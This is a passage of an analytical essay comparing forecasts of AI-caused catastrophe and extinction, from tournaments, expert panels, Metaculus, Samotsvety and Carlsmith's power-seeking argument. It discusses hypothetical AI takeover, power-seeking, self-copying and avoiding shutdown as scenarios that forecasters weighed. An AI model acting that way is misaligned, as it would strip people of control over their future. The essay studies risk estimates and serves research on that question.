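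Readers often confuse these numbers with the tournament's figures for all risks together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, recalled those same two numbers as the results for AI. If people can so easily misreport which risks a figure covers, they are unlikely to convey a capability stage that was never in the wording.

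The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. This could be a sign that better judges see less risk, but Hadshar warns that the superforecasters' scores may reflect familiarity more than accuracy. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

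### Which AI the teams had in mind

In their written arguments about AI, the teams mainly discussed whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way of killing so many people.

Participants with low forecasts argued that scaling up existing methods would not produce AGI, that a further breakthrough was needed, and that earlier predictions of AGI had failed. Those with high forecasts replied that progress had been faster than expected and showed no clear sign of slowing. Both sides assumed that AI as it stood in 2022 was not the danger. One team wrote that extinction would probably require "AGI rather than say today's level AI".

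Other teams considered different systems. On the extinction question, one described an AI of roughly human intelligence that redesigns itself until it is superintelligent, and only then finds ways to exterminate people. Another granted that a hostile superintelligence might exist, but thought it would take an enormous effort to track down almost everybody. On the 10% question, one team included narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), which could cause a disaster if people used it in war, in work on pathogens, or to run the energy or food supply.

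The outcome a question asks about can therefore change the capability stage that forecasters imagine. Superforecasters thought a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people was 5.6 times as likely as near-extinction, and AI experts thought it was four times as likely. Part of that difference presumably comes from weak AI that could help start a nuclear war but could not kill the survivors, and part from powerful AI that kills many people but has no reason to kill the rest. The median forecasts don't show how much each scenario contributes.

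Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, regretted that it had spread its debates over 59 questions. In remarks quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, he says he would have preferred to concentrate on when AGI becomes dangerous if it is not aligned, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman levels. He guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact this century was due to differing views on how powerful AI would be.

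### What a low figure can mean

Two forecasters could both estimate a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but for opposite reasons. One might think there is a 2% chance that AI strong enough to wipe out humanity will exist by then, and a 19% chance that it will do so if it exists (0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038). The other might think there is a 95% chance that such AI will exist, and a 0.4% chance that it will cause extinction if it exists (0.95 × 0.004 = 0.0038).

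If both forecasters learned that this AI would arrive next year, the first forecaster's estimate should rise to about 19%, while the second's would barely change. A government that finds 0.38% reassuring about the safety of powerful AI is assuming that the figure reflects the second forecaster's view, when it may reflect the first's.

A low extinction forecast may also come from someone who expects AI to take over but leave people alive. Several teams argued that an AI would have no reason to kill everyone in remote places. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. A forecaster could accept these arguments and still expect humanity to permanently lose control of its future.

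Superforecasters seem to have had more than one reason for their low estimates of extinction risk. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was only 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or that transformed the world as much as if it could. This fits the view that dangerous AI will not arrive in time to cause extinction by 2100. But when they were asked to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, so doubts about AGI's arrival cannot fully explain their low estimates.

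The 13% also depends heavily on the definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the tournament itself, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. That question had its own criteria, which the same people evidently considered much easier to meet. The two figures could therefore be cited to show either that superforecasters expect powerful AI within decades or that they don't.

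### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in which AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

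| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Result on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These errors most weaken low risk estimates that depended on slow progress. A forecaster who put 2% on dangerous AI existing by 2100, and was surprised by all four results, has good reason to raise that figure. An AI's Olympiad medal gives very little reason to revise an estimate that was low because the forecaster expected strong AI but thought extinction too difficult to bring about.

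Superforecasters expected slower progress than AI experts and also gave a lower risk, which suggests that the two forecasts are linked. This is weak evidence because there are only two groups and they differ in many other ways. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

Other results weaken the case that the low figures are mainly a mistake about timing. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most did not want to change their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament's results, reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A dispute simply about the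 speed of progress should have shown up in the near-term forecasts too.

Across all the questions that could be checked, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimate of any long-run risk, so the accuracy scores don't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The scores also covered hydrogen prices, carbon capture and bioweapons, which makes them a poor measure of who understood AI. A forecaster who correctly expected climate technology to disappoint could score well and still be wrong about every AI milestone.

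The 2030 questions should be more informative. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom's judgment is an odd way to define AGI, but the question does test whether people expect a particular stage to arrive, and an Olympiad result is only indirect evidence of that.

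### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The tournament changed few minds, so the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second project, which brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the organisers found them through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31.

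The project's main question was "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?" During the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Like the tournament questions, this one specifies a cause and a date but no capability stage.

The organisers also asked about "powerful AI", which they defined as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of it by 2100 and the concerned group 88%, so the sceptics also thought human-level AI was likely to arrive. Even if all the risk came in worlds with powerful AI, the risk given its arrival would be about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 0.90) and about 23% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 0.88), which leaves the gap as wide as before.

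The two groups differed much more over what comes later. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of unanswered questions includes why the sceptics expected such a long gap after powerful AI and when they thought superintelligence would arrive. One organiser later wrote that superintelligence-like capabilities were among the things they most wished they had asked about.

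The 0.12% is hard to interpret without knowing when the sceptic expects superintelligence. A sceptic who expects it in 2300 could think it extremely dangerous and still give a tiny probability for this century. In the two-stage formula, the figure would then be evidence of a low hazard for human-level AI (h1) but almost no evidence about the hazard of superintelligence (h2). If the sceptic expects superintelligence by 2060, the same 0.12% implies that both hazards are low.

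The longer-range forecasts suggest that much of the disagreement is about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These figures are close partly because the set was broader than existential catastrophe, and included a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger thinks that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when the danger will come.

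The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities, as well as cognitive ones, to do severe damage. In their view, a scale based only on cognitive skill is incomplete, because an AI could beat people at almost all office work and still need them to run a mine or a chip factory.

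The organisers asked what participants would think if METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body found by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from roughly 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be reassured if no such abilities were found by 2030. Even so, the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

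### When the outcome leaves out most takeovers

Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse as existential catastrophes. They defined unrecoverable collapse as a period of at least a million years in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He would expect the economy to grow enormously after a takeover rather than shrink, and he thinks the AIs in charge would probably keep some humans alive. In one of his examples, AIs seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything.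 Neither example meets the definition, although humanity permanently loses control in both.

One of the organisers replied that they had wanted something closer to a loss of humanity's long-term potential, but could not write satisfactory criteria for judging whether it had happened. Their concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The organisers also asked about the chance of more than 60% of humans dying within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

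The definition of catastrophe does not seem to have created the disagreement, since the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe and still 32 times theirs for mass death. But the sceptics' estimate rises about eightfold when the outcome is mass death instead of existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's rises by little more than half. The sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe was evidently low partly because they expected some people to survive.

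The reply is a weaker answer to Greenblatt's main point, because a peaceful takeover would not kill 60% of people either. The organiser partly accepted this and welcomed his suggestion that future questions should be about AI control of resources and power. Such a question would probably also cover different systems. AIs of roughly human ability could gradually come to own most of an economy in which people had given them legal rights, even if they could not kill everyone.

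### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is an online platform that combines forecasts from anyone who registers into a community prediction. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, published its members' combined answers to several questions about AI. Four figures from these two sources are fairly close together, although the questions differ greatly.

| Source | What the figure is the probability of | System specified | Figure |
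|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI being the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs by 2100 | Neither | 27% |
| Metaculus | Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives in the 2030s | AGI, as the assumed system | 28% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | In effect, a minimum level for the failing system | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | AGI, as the assumed system | 38% |

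The 27% estimate is for a question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018). Another page on the site lists that value, but the question's own page shows 30%. Both figures estimate the probability that a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be caused by AI. Metaculus defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, and attributes it to AI if it results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". This wording, as quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, doesn't specify a capability stage.

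Multiplying this share by the chance of a catastrophe gives the total risk. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) did this with the Metaculus values of June 2022 and got a 3.06% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 1.56% chance of near-extinction. Those figures imply that about half of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, whereas the tournament superforecasters' medians imply less than a fifth would. Metaculus users may have been picturing stronger systems, or may just have thought survivors less likely.

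The other Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend...* (2022), does specify a stage, AGI. The community predictions were 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. The obvious explanation for the decline is that a later arrival gives people more time to learn how to make AGI safe. The decline may also reflect the time left before the question closes in 2125. If forecasters count all harm up to that date, AGI in 2027 leaves nearly a century for stronger successors to appear and cause harm, while AGI in 2080 leaves less than half as long. The phrase "posed by AGI" does not make clear whether harm from those successors counts.

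These predictions are hard to reconcile with the platform's other numbers. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* records a median of 33% for a global catastrophe, and 27% of that is about 9%. If AGI brings at least a 15% risk whenever it arrives, a total of 9% implies at most about a 60% chance that it arrives by 2100. The numbers do not strictly contradict each other, because the two values may come from different dates, different people may have answered each question, and an existential catastrophe need not kill 10% of people. A co-founder of Samotsvety gives Metaculus forecasts on AI little weight, partly because the platform rewards quick, shallow predictions on many questions.

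Samotsvety's members had prepared more thoroughly. Most had read at least part of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and they had discussed it section by section over several weeks. The group combined its forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. The eleven forecasts for takeover by 2100 ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The combined figure was 25% for the whole group and 14% for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

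Samotsvety (2022) words that question as the probability of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". APS is Carlsmith's term for systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The condition is that no catastrophe of any kind happens before such AI exists. A nuclear war or a pandemic before then would break it, just as an accident with weaker AI would. The group's question about transformative AI supports this reading, because its matching phrase, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", makes sense only as a condition about time.

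The condition excludes takeovers by weaker AI before any APS system exists, so the failing system will almost always be at the APS level or above. The 25% is therefore more informative about capability stage than any of the tournament's figures. However, the condition sets no upper limit on capability. It also doesn't assume that APS systems will be built, so the 25% already accounts for the chance that they never are.

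The group's other answers allow a rough estimate of how much the condition matters. Members gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that condition. The FTX Foundation, a charitable funder that had requested the AGI forecasts, defined AGI partly by its economic effect, so the two terms cover similar systems. If they covered the same systems, the difference would imply about a 10% chance of a catastrophe coming first (1 − 0.73 ÷ 0.81). The risk of takeover without the condition would then be about 22.5%, ignoring takeovers by weaker AI.

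That adjustment is far too small to explain the gap between Samotsvety's 25% and the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%. The difference in outcome probably explains more, since Samotsvety's estimate was for takeover and the tournament's was for near-extinction. The rest could come from how soon each group expected capable AI or how dangerous they thought it would be. Only Samotsvety's question specified even a minimum level of AI capability.

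## Forecasts made on the assumption of a given level of AI

Samotsvety's members and the tournament's superforecasters were different people answering different questions, so the gap between their figures can't show how much assuming a given level of AI affects a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had the same people estimate a risk under different assumptions about AI, which comes closer to testing this.

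### The 2022 follow-up survey

The institute's 2022 tournament had no extinction question that assumed a level of AI. In the survey after it, participants estimated the probability of human extinction assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070, and again assuming that transformative AI (TAI) had. AGI meant cheap AI that was "fully substitutable for human labor", or an equally profound transformation of the world by AI. TAI meant that the world economy's real output in one year was more than 15% higher than in any earlier full year.

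Not everyone in the tournament answered the survey, so Hadshar compares the survey answers with the same people's tournament forecasts. Their median tournament forecasts were lower than those of the full groups.

| Assumption | Extinction by | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| TAI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
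| TAI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

When forecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose more than fourfold and the experts' rose threefold. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than whether AGI arrives by that date.

The experts gave a lower risk for TAI (3%) than for AGI (6%), perhaps because of how the terms were defined. The definition of TAI mentions only economic growth, not AI. The world must get through a year of enormous growth to meet it, so the TAI estimate leaves out any attack by a hostile AI before that growth. With only 23 experts, though, a few people's answers could account for the difference.

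The comparison is flawed because the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up question was about "human extinction" with no cause given. Many participants probably assumed that AI was meant, since the question began with AGI, but taken literally, the question also covers nuclear war and pandemics. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the tournament medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same figures that superforecasters and AI experts gave when they assumed AGI. If participants took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may have made no difference to their forecasts.

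That is probably too pessimistic. The superforecasters' separate medians for extinction from pathogens, nuclear weapons and natural disasters add up to only about 0.09%, which would make AI responsible for nearly all of the 1%. But adding the tournament's 0.38% for AI brings the sum to only about half of what superforecasters gave for all causes, so it isn't clear from their answers which reading they had in mind.

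It is tempting to work backwards from these medians to a probability of AGI. If all the extinction risk came from worlds with AGI by 2070, dividing 0.225% by 1% would give a 22.5% chance of such a world. When superforecasters estimated that chance directly, their median was 13%. For the experts, the same division gives 33% for AGI and 67% for TAI. Dividing works for one person's probabilities, but not for medians, as three invented forecasters show:

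| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Risk if AGI arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 90% | 0.25% | 0.225% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.225% |

The two risk medians match those of the real superforecasters, and dividing them again gives 22.5%. None of the three forecasters gives AGI a 22.5% chance, and their median probability for AGI is more than twice that. With the real data, the division also leaves out AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, and it combines a question about AI with one that has no stated cause.

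Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' median, nearly as large an effect as assuming AGI. Some of the increase may reflect other dangers, but an extra century also allows time for much stronger AI. Such AI could arrive even in the thirty years from 2070 to 2100. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the most cited AI authors gave a median 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of human-level AI. Participants at AGI conferences gave 90%. If an expert who answers 6% thinks that human-level AI is harmless in itself, the implied risk from the stronger AI, if it is built in those thirty years, is 12% using the first group's estimate and 6.7% using the second's.

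### The panel's three scenarios

The institute's newer project describes the assumed AI in much more detail. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Every month, the experts and groups of superforecasters and members of the public answer a new set of questions, called a wave. For the first wave, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) set out three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

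| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Automated researchers do years of work in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
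| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional and is typically at least as reliable. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

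On the rough scale of capability stages, the rapid scenario is at about the point where AI automates AI research, since systems that do years of research in days could presumably work on AI too. None of the scenarios describes a superintelligence or specifies what aims the AI has and whether people can still switch it off.

### Risk after slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did this on the assumption of slow progress up to 2030 and on the assumption of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

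| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid ÷ slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. A likely reason the increase is smaller for later dates is that a world with slow progress can catch up. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

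If progress is slow up to 2030, many experts would presumably expect AGI later, but still by 2100. The 2% therefore includes the risk from every later stage AI could reach in the seventy years after 2030, not just the risk from an AI that remains a capable assistant.

The forecasts for the rapid scenario have the same limit. In the median forecasts, about nine tenths of the risk by 2100 comes after 2030, and half comes after 2050. Like the 2022 follow-up, this question specifies only the AI assumed to exist, not the AI that causes the catastrophe, so a catastrophe in 2080 could come from a system far more capable than the AI of 2030. To isolate the risk from the rapid scenario's own AI, the panel would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before much more capable AI exists.

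The tenth wave gives some evidence of what experts expect after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert who assumed rapid progress expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The 5% figure is more than double the recent rate but far below the 15% that counted as TAI in the 2022 survey. Someone who expected the AI of 2030 to become a superintelligence within a few years would probably forecast much faster growth, or a collapse. The typical expert therefore seems to expect more gradual change, at least until 2050, although those with the highest risk estimates may not.

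The panel's figures also cover more than AI acting against people's wishes. The institute describes the catastrophe both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related", and a terrorist's use of an obedient system to design a virus fits the second description better than the first. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Some panelists who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

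The gap between 2% and 10% doesn't isolate the effect of AI's abilities, because the scenarios also differ in speed of progress. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. The same AI might be less dangerous if it arrived in 2060, as the Metaculus forecasts for different AGI dates also suggest. A world with rapid progress probably also has more investment in AI and fewer effective limits on it. The institute claims only to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

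The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI that surpasses the best humans. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prevent larger ones. Some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In the two-stage formula, an early accident could reduce the hazard of later systems.

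The choice of forecasters seems to affect the estimates about as much as the assumed level of AI does. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who weren't asked to assume any level of AI, gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, which is higher than the panel's median estimate for rapid progress. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13%, close to the panel's figure for slow progress.

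### How slow the slow scenario is

Soon after the panel's first results came out, a critic objected that respondents had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, which is itself very advanced. Household robots were one example, since Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable one until 2032. The critic considered the AI in the slow scenario to be AGI or close to it, and put the chance of anyone building it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Calling the scenario "slow", the critic argued, might lead respondents to treat it as the least progress that could happen.

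One of the panel's organisers replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that fits best, so "slow" includes anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. The organiser said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

More recent evidence weakens the critic's view on software. In May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Doing half of all eight-hour jobs is not far beyond that. AI's proofs of famous mathematical problems also exceed the slow scenario, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. The critic's objection about robots is still fair.

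The dispute affects how to read the ninth wave. A respondent who assumes slow progress is already imagining an AI that outdoes the systems of 2025, so the 2% is not a baseline for a world in which AI stopped improving that year. The organiser's reply also complicates the assumption of rapid progress. If panellists took "rapid" to include anything faster, those who think superintelligence could arrive by 2030 had to count it there, so the assumption sets a minimum level for AI in 2030 but no maximum.

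### Why 23% is not the chance of rapid progress

An overall risk estimate would need to average the risk across the scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. The panel's first report seems to provide the weights. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The institute's summary of the ninth wave has no risk figure for moderate progress, but if that figure is between 2% and 10%, the weighted average for 2100 would be between 3.8% and 7.8%.

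This calculation fails because the 23% is a forecast of how panellists will vote. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that announced the panel, quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

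A predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23%. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist recognises it, and otherwise expects no votes for "rapid", should also answer 23%. The correct weight for the rapid scenario is zero for the first person and 23% for the second. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 26% (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10).

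At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, so the published average may mix predicted votes with people's own probabilities. The organisers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute something definite to score the forecasts against.

Researchers can keep that advantage and still ask for probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but their respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% and superforecasters 12.6%. Those probabilities could be used to weight the same respondents' forecasts, but those forecasts were about the economy. Applying the probabilities to the panel's catastrophe figures would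 combine one group's beliefs about progress with another group's beliefs about danger.

Karger and colleagues also checked whether each person's forecasts for the separate scenarios were consistent with their overall forecast, and let people revise answers that conflicted. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, specifying the level of AI would make estimates easier to compare but would not resolve most of the disagreement.

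## Estimates that show their steps

The panel's experts gave one number for each scenario, so readers have to guess how they reached it. Some researchers instead break an estimate into steps and put a probability on each. This makes it easier to see which kind of AI the researchers have in mind, and how much of the total depends on whether that AI arrives within the period the estimate covers.

The best-known estimate of this type comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. They concern APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which also appear in Samotsvety's forecast. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

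| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
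| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has 20% doubt about premise 2, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without any system that plans and understands its position in the world. On premise 3, he worries that developers have little direct control over a system's aims, because they search for systems that perform well on some measure. Evolution similarly selected for passing on genes and produced people who use birth control. But he gives the premise only 40%, because developers can also limit a system's abilities and circumstances, and because tests should reveal many problems before release.

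He expects smaller failures, or "warning shots", to come before any trillion-dollar one, so premise 4 requires people to have responded badly to them. The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is also large, because a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have, so it need not kill anyone. The 5% excludes people misusing obedient AI. It also excludes power-seeking disasters that don't satisfy every premise, for which he would add a percentage point or two. One of his examples is power-seeking by systems that fall short of the APS definition, so he does consider weaker AI, but it accounts for very little of the number.

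He treats all these figures as tentative. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises.

### A low bar with no ceiling

An APS system has to outperform any human at certain kinds of work that "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power" in today's world. Carlsmith has in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller ones, but it should automate its tasks almost completely.

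It must also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world that covers the effects of gaining and keeping power. Roughly, the system should be about as good as a person at predicting what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and it should use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, makes plans, but it models only the board.

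This definition is hard to place on the rough scale of capability stages. The AI Impacts surveys' high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to do every task, whereas an APS system could be a brilliant hacker that knows no chemistry. But HLMI only has to outperform human workers, not the best humans, and it needs no objectives of its own.

Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar that includes weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he asks readers to remember this when they assign probabilities. His preferred threshold is close to HLMI, but he thinks AI could become dangerous before reaching it. He doubts that any threshold includes all the dangerous systems and no others.

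The definition therefore sets a minimum capability for the failing system but no maximum. A hacking system that barely qualifies and a superintelligence are both APS systems, and a takeover by either before 2070 could satisfy all six premises.

Carlsmith doesn't say how capable he expects systems to be when the failure comes, but several passages suggest they would be some way above the minimum. He expects strong pressure to make the leading systems more capable, which would make any safety method that works only on limited systems inadequate. Weaker systems are also easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, while stronger ones can better predict which attempts would fail. A system that beats the best individual workers might still lose to the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI.

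Other passages suggest a lower capability stage. He says misaligned systems could fall anywhere between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and that many moderately capable ones might together push people out of power. He does not assume superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or a single system that dominates the world.

Carlsmith's six probabilities are consistent with several ways of dividing the risk between capability stages. Once APS systems are feasible, the probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 7.9%. Suppose there is a 70% chance, a figure invented for illustration, that systems far above the APS minimum follow before 2070. If systems that barely qualify carry a 1% risk, the stronger ones must carry about 10%. If the barely qualifying systems carry 5%, the stronger ones carry only about 4%.

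### What happens when the first premise comes true

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology, and evidence about it has accumulated since 2021. Whether AI in 2026 already meets the definition depends on how strictly one reads it.

AI has solved famous mathematical problems, which shows that it can beat the best humans in at least one kind of research. But skill at mathematics gives less direct power than skill at hacking or military strategy. The three-hour software tasks in METR's estimate for the Mythos preview require planning, but an AI's ability to do them doesn't mean it can automate almost all software engineering.

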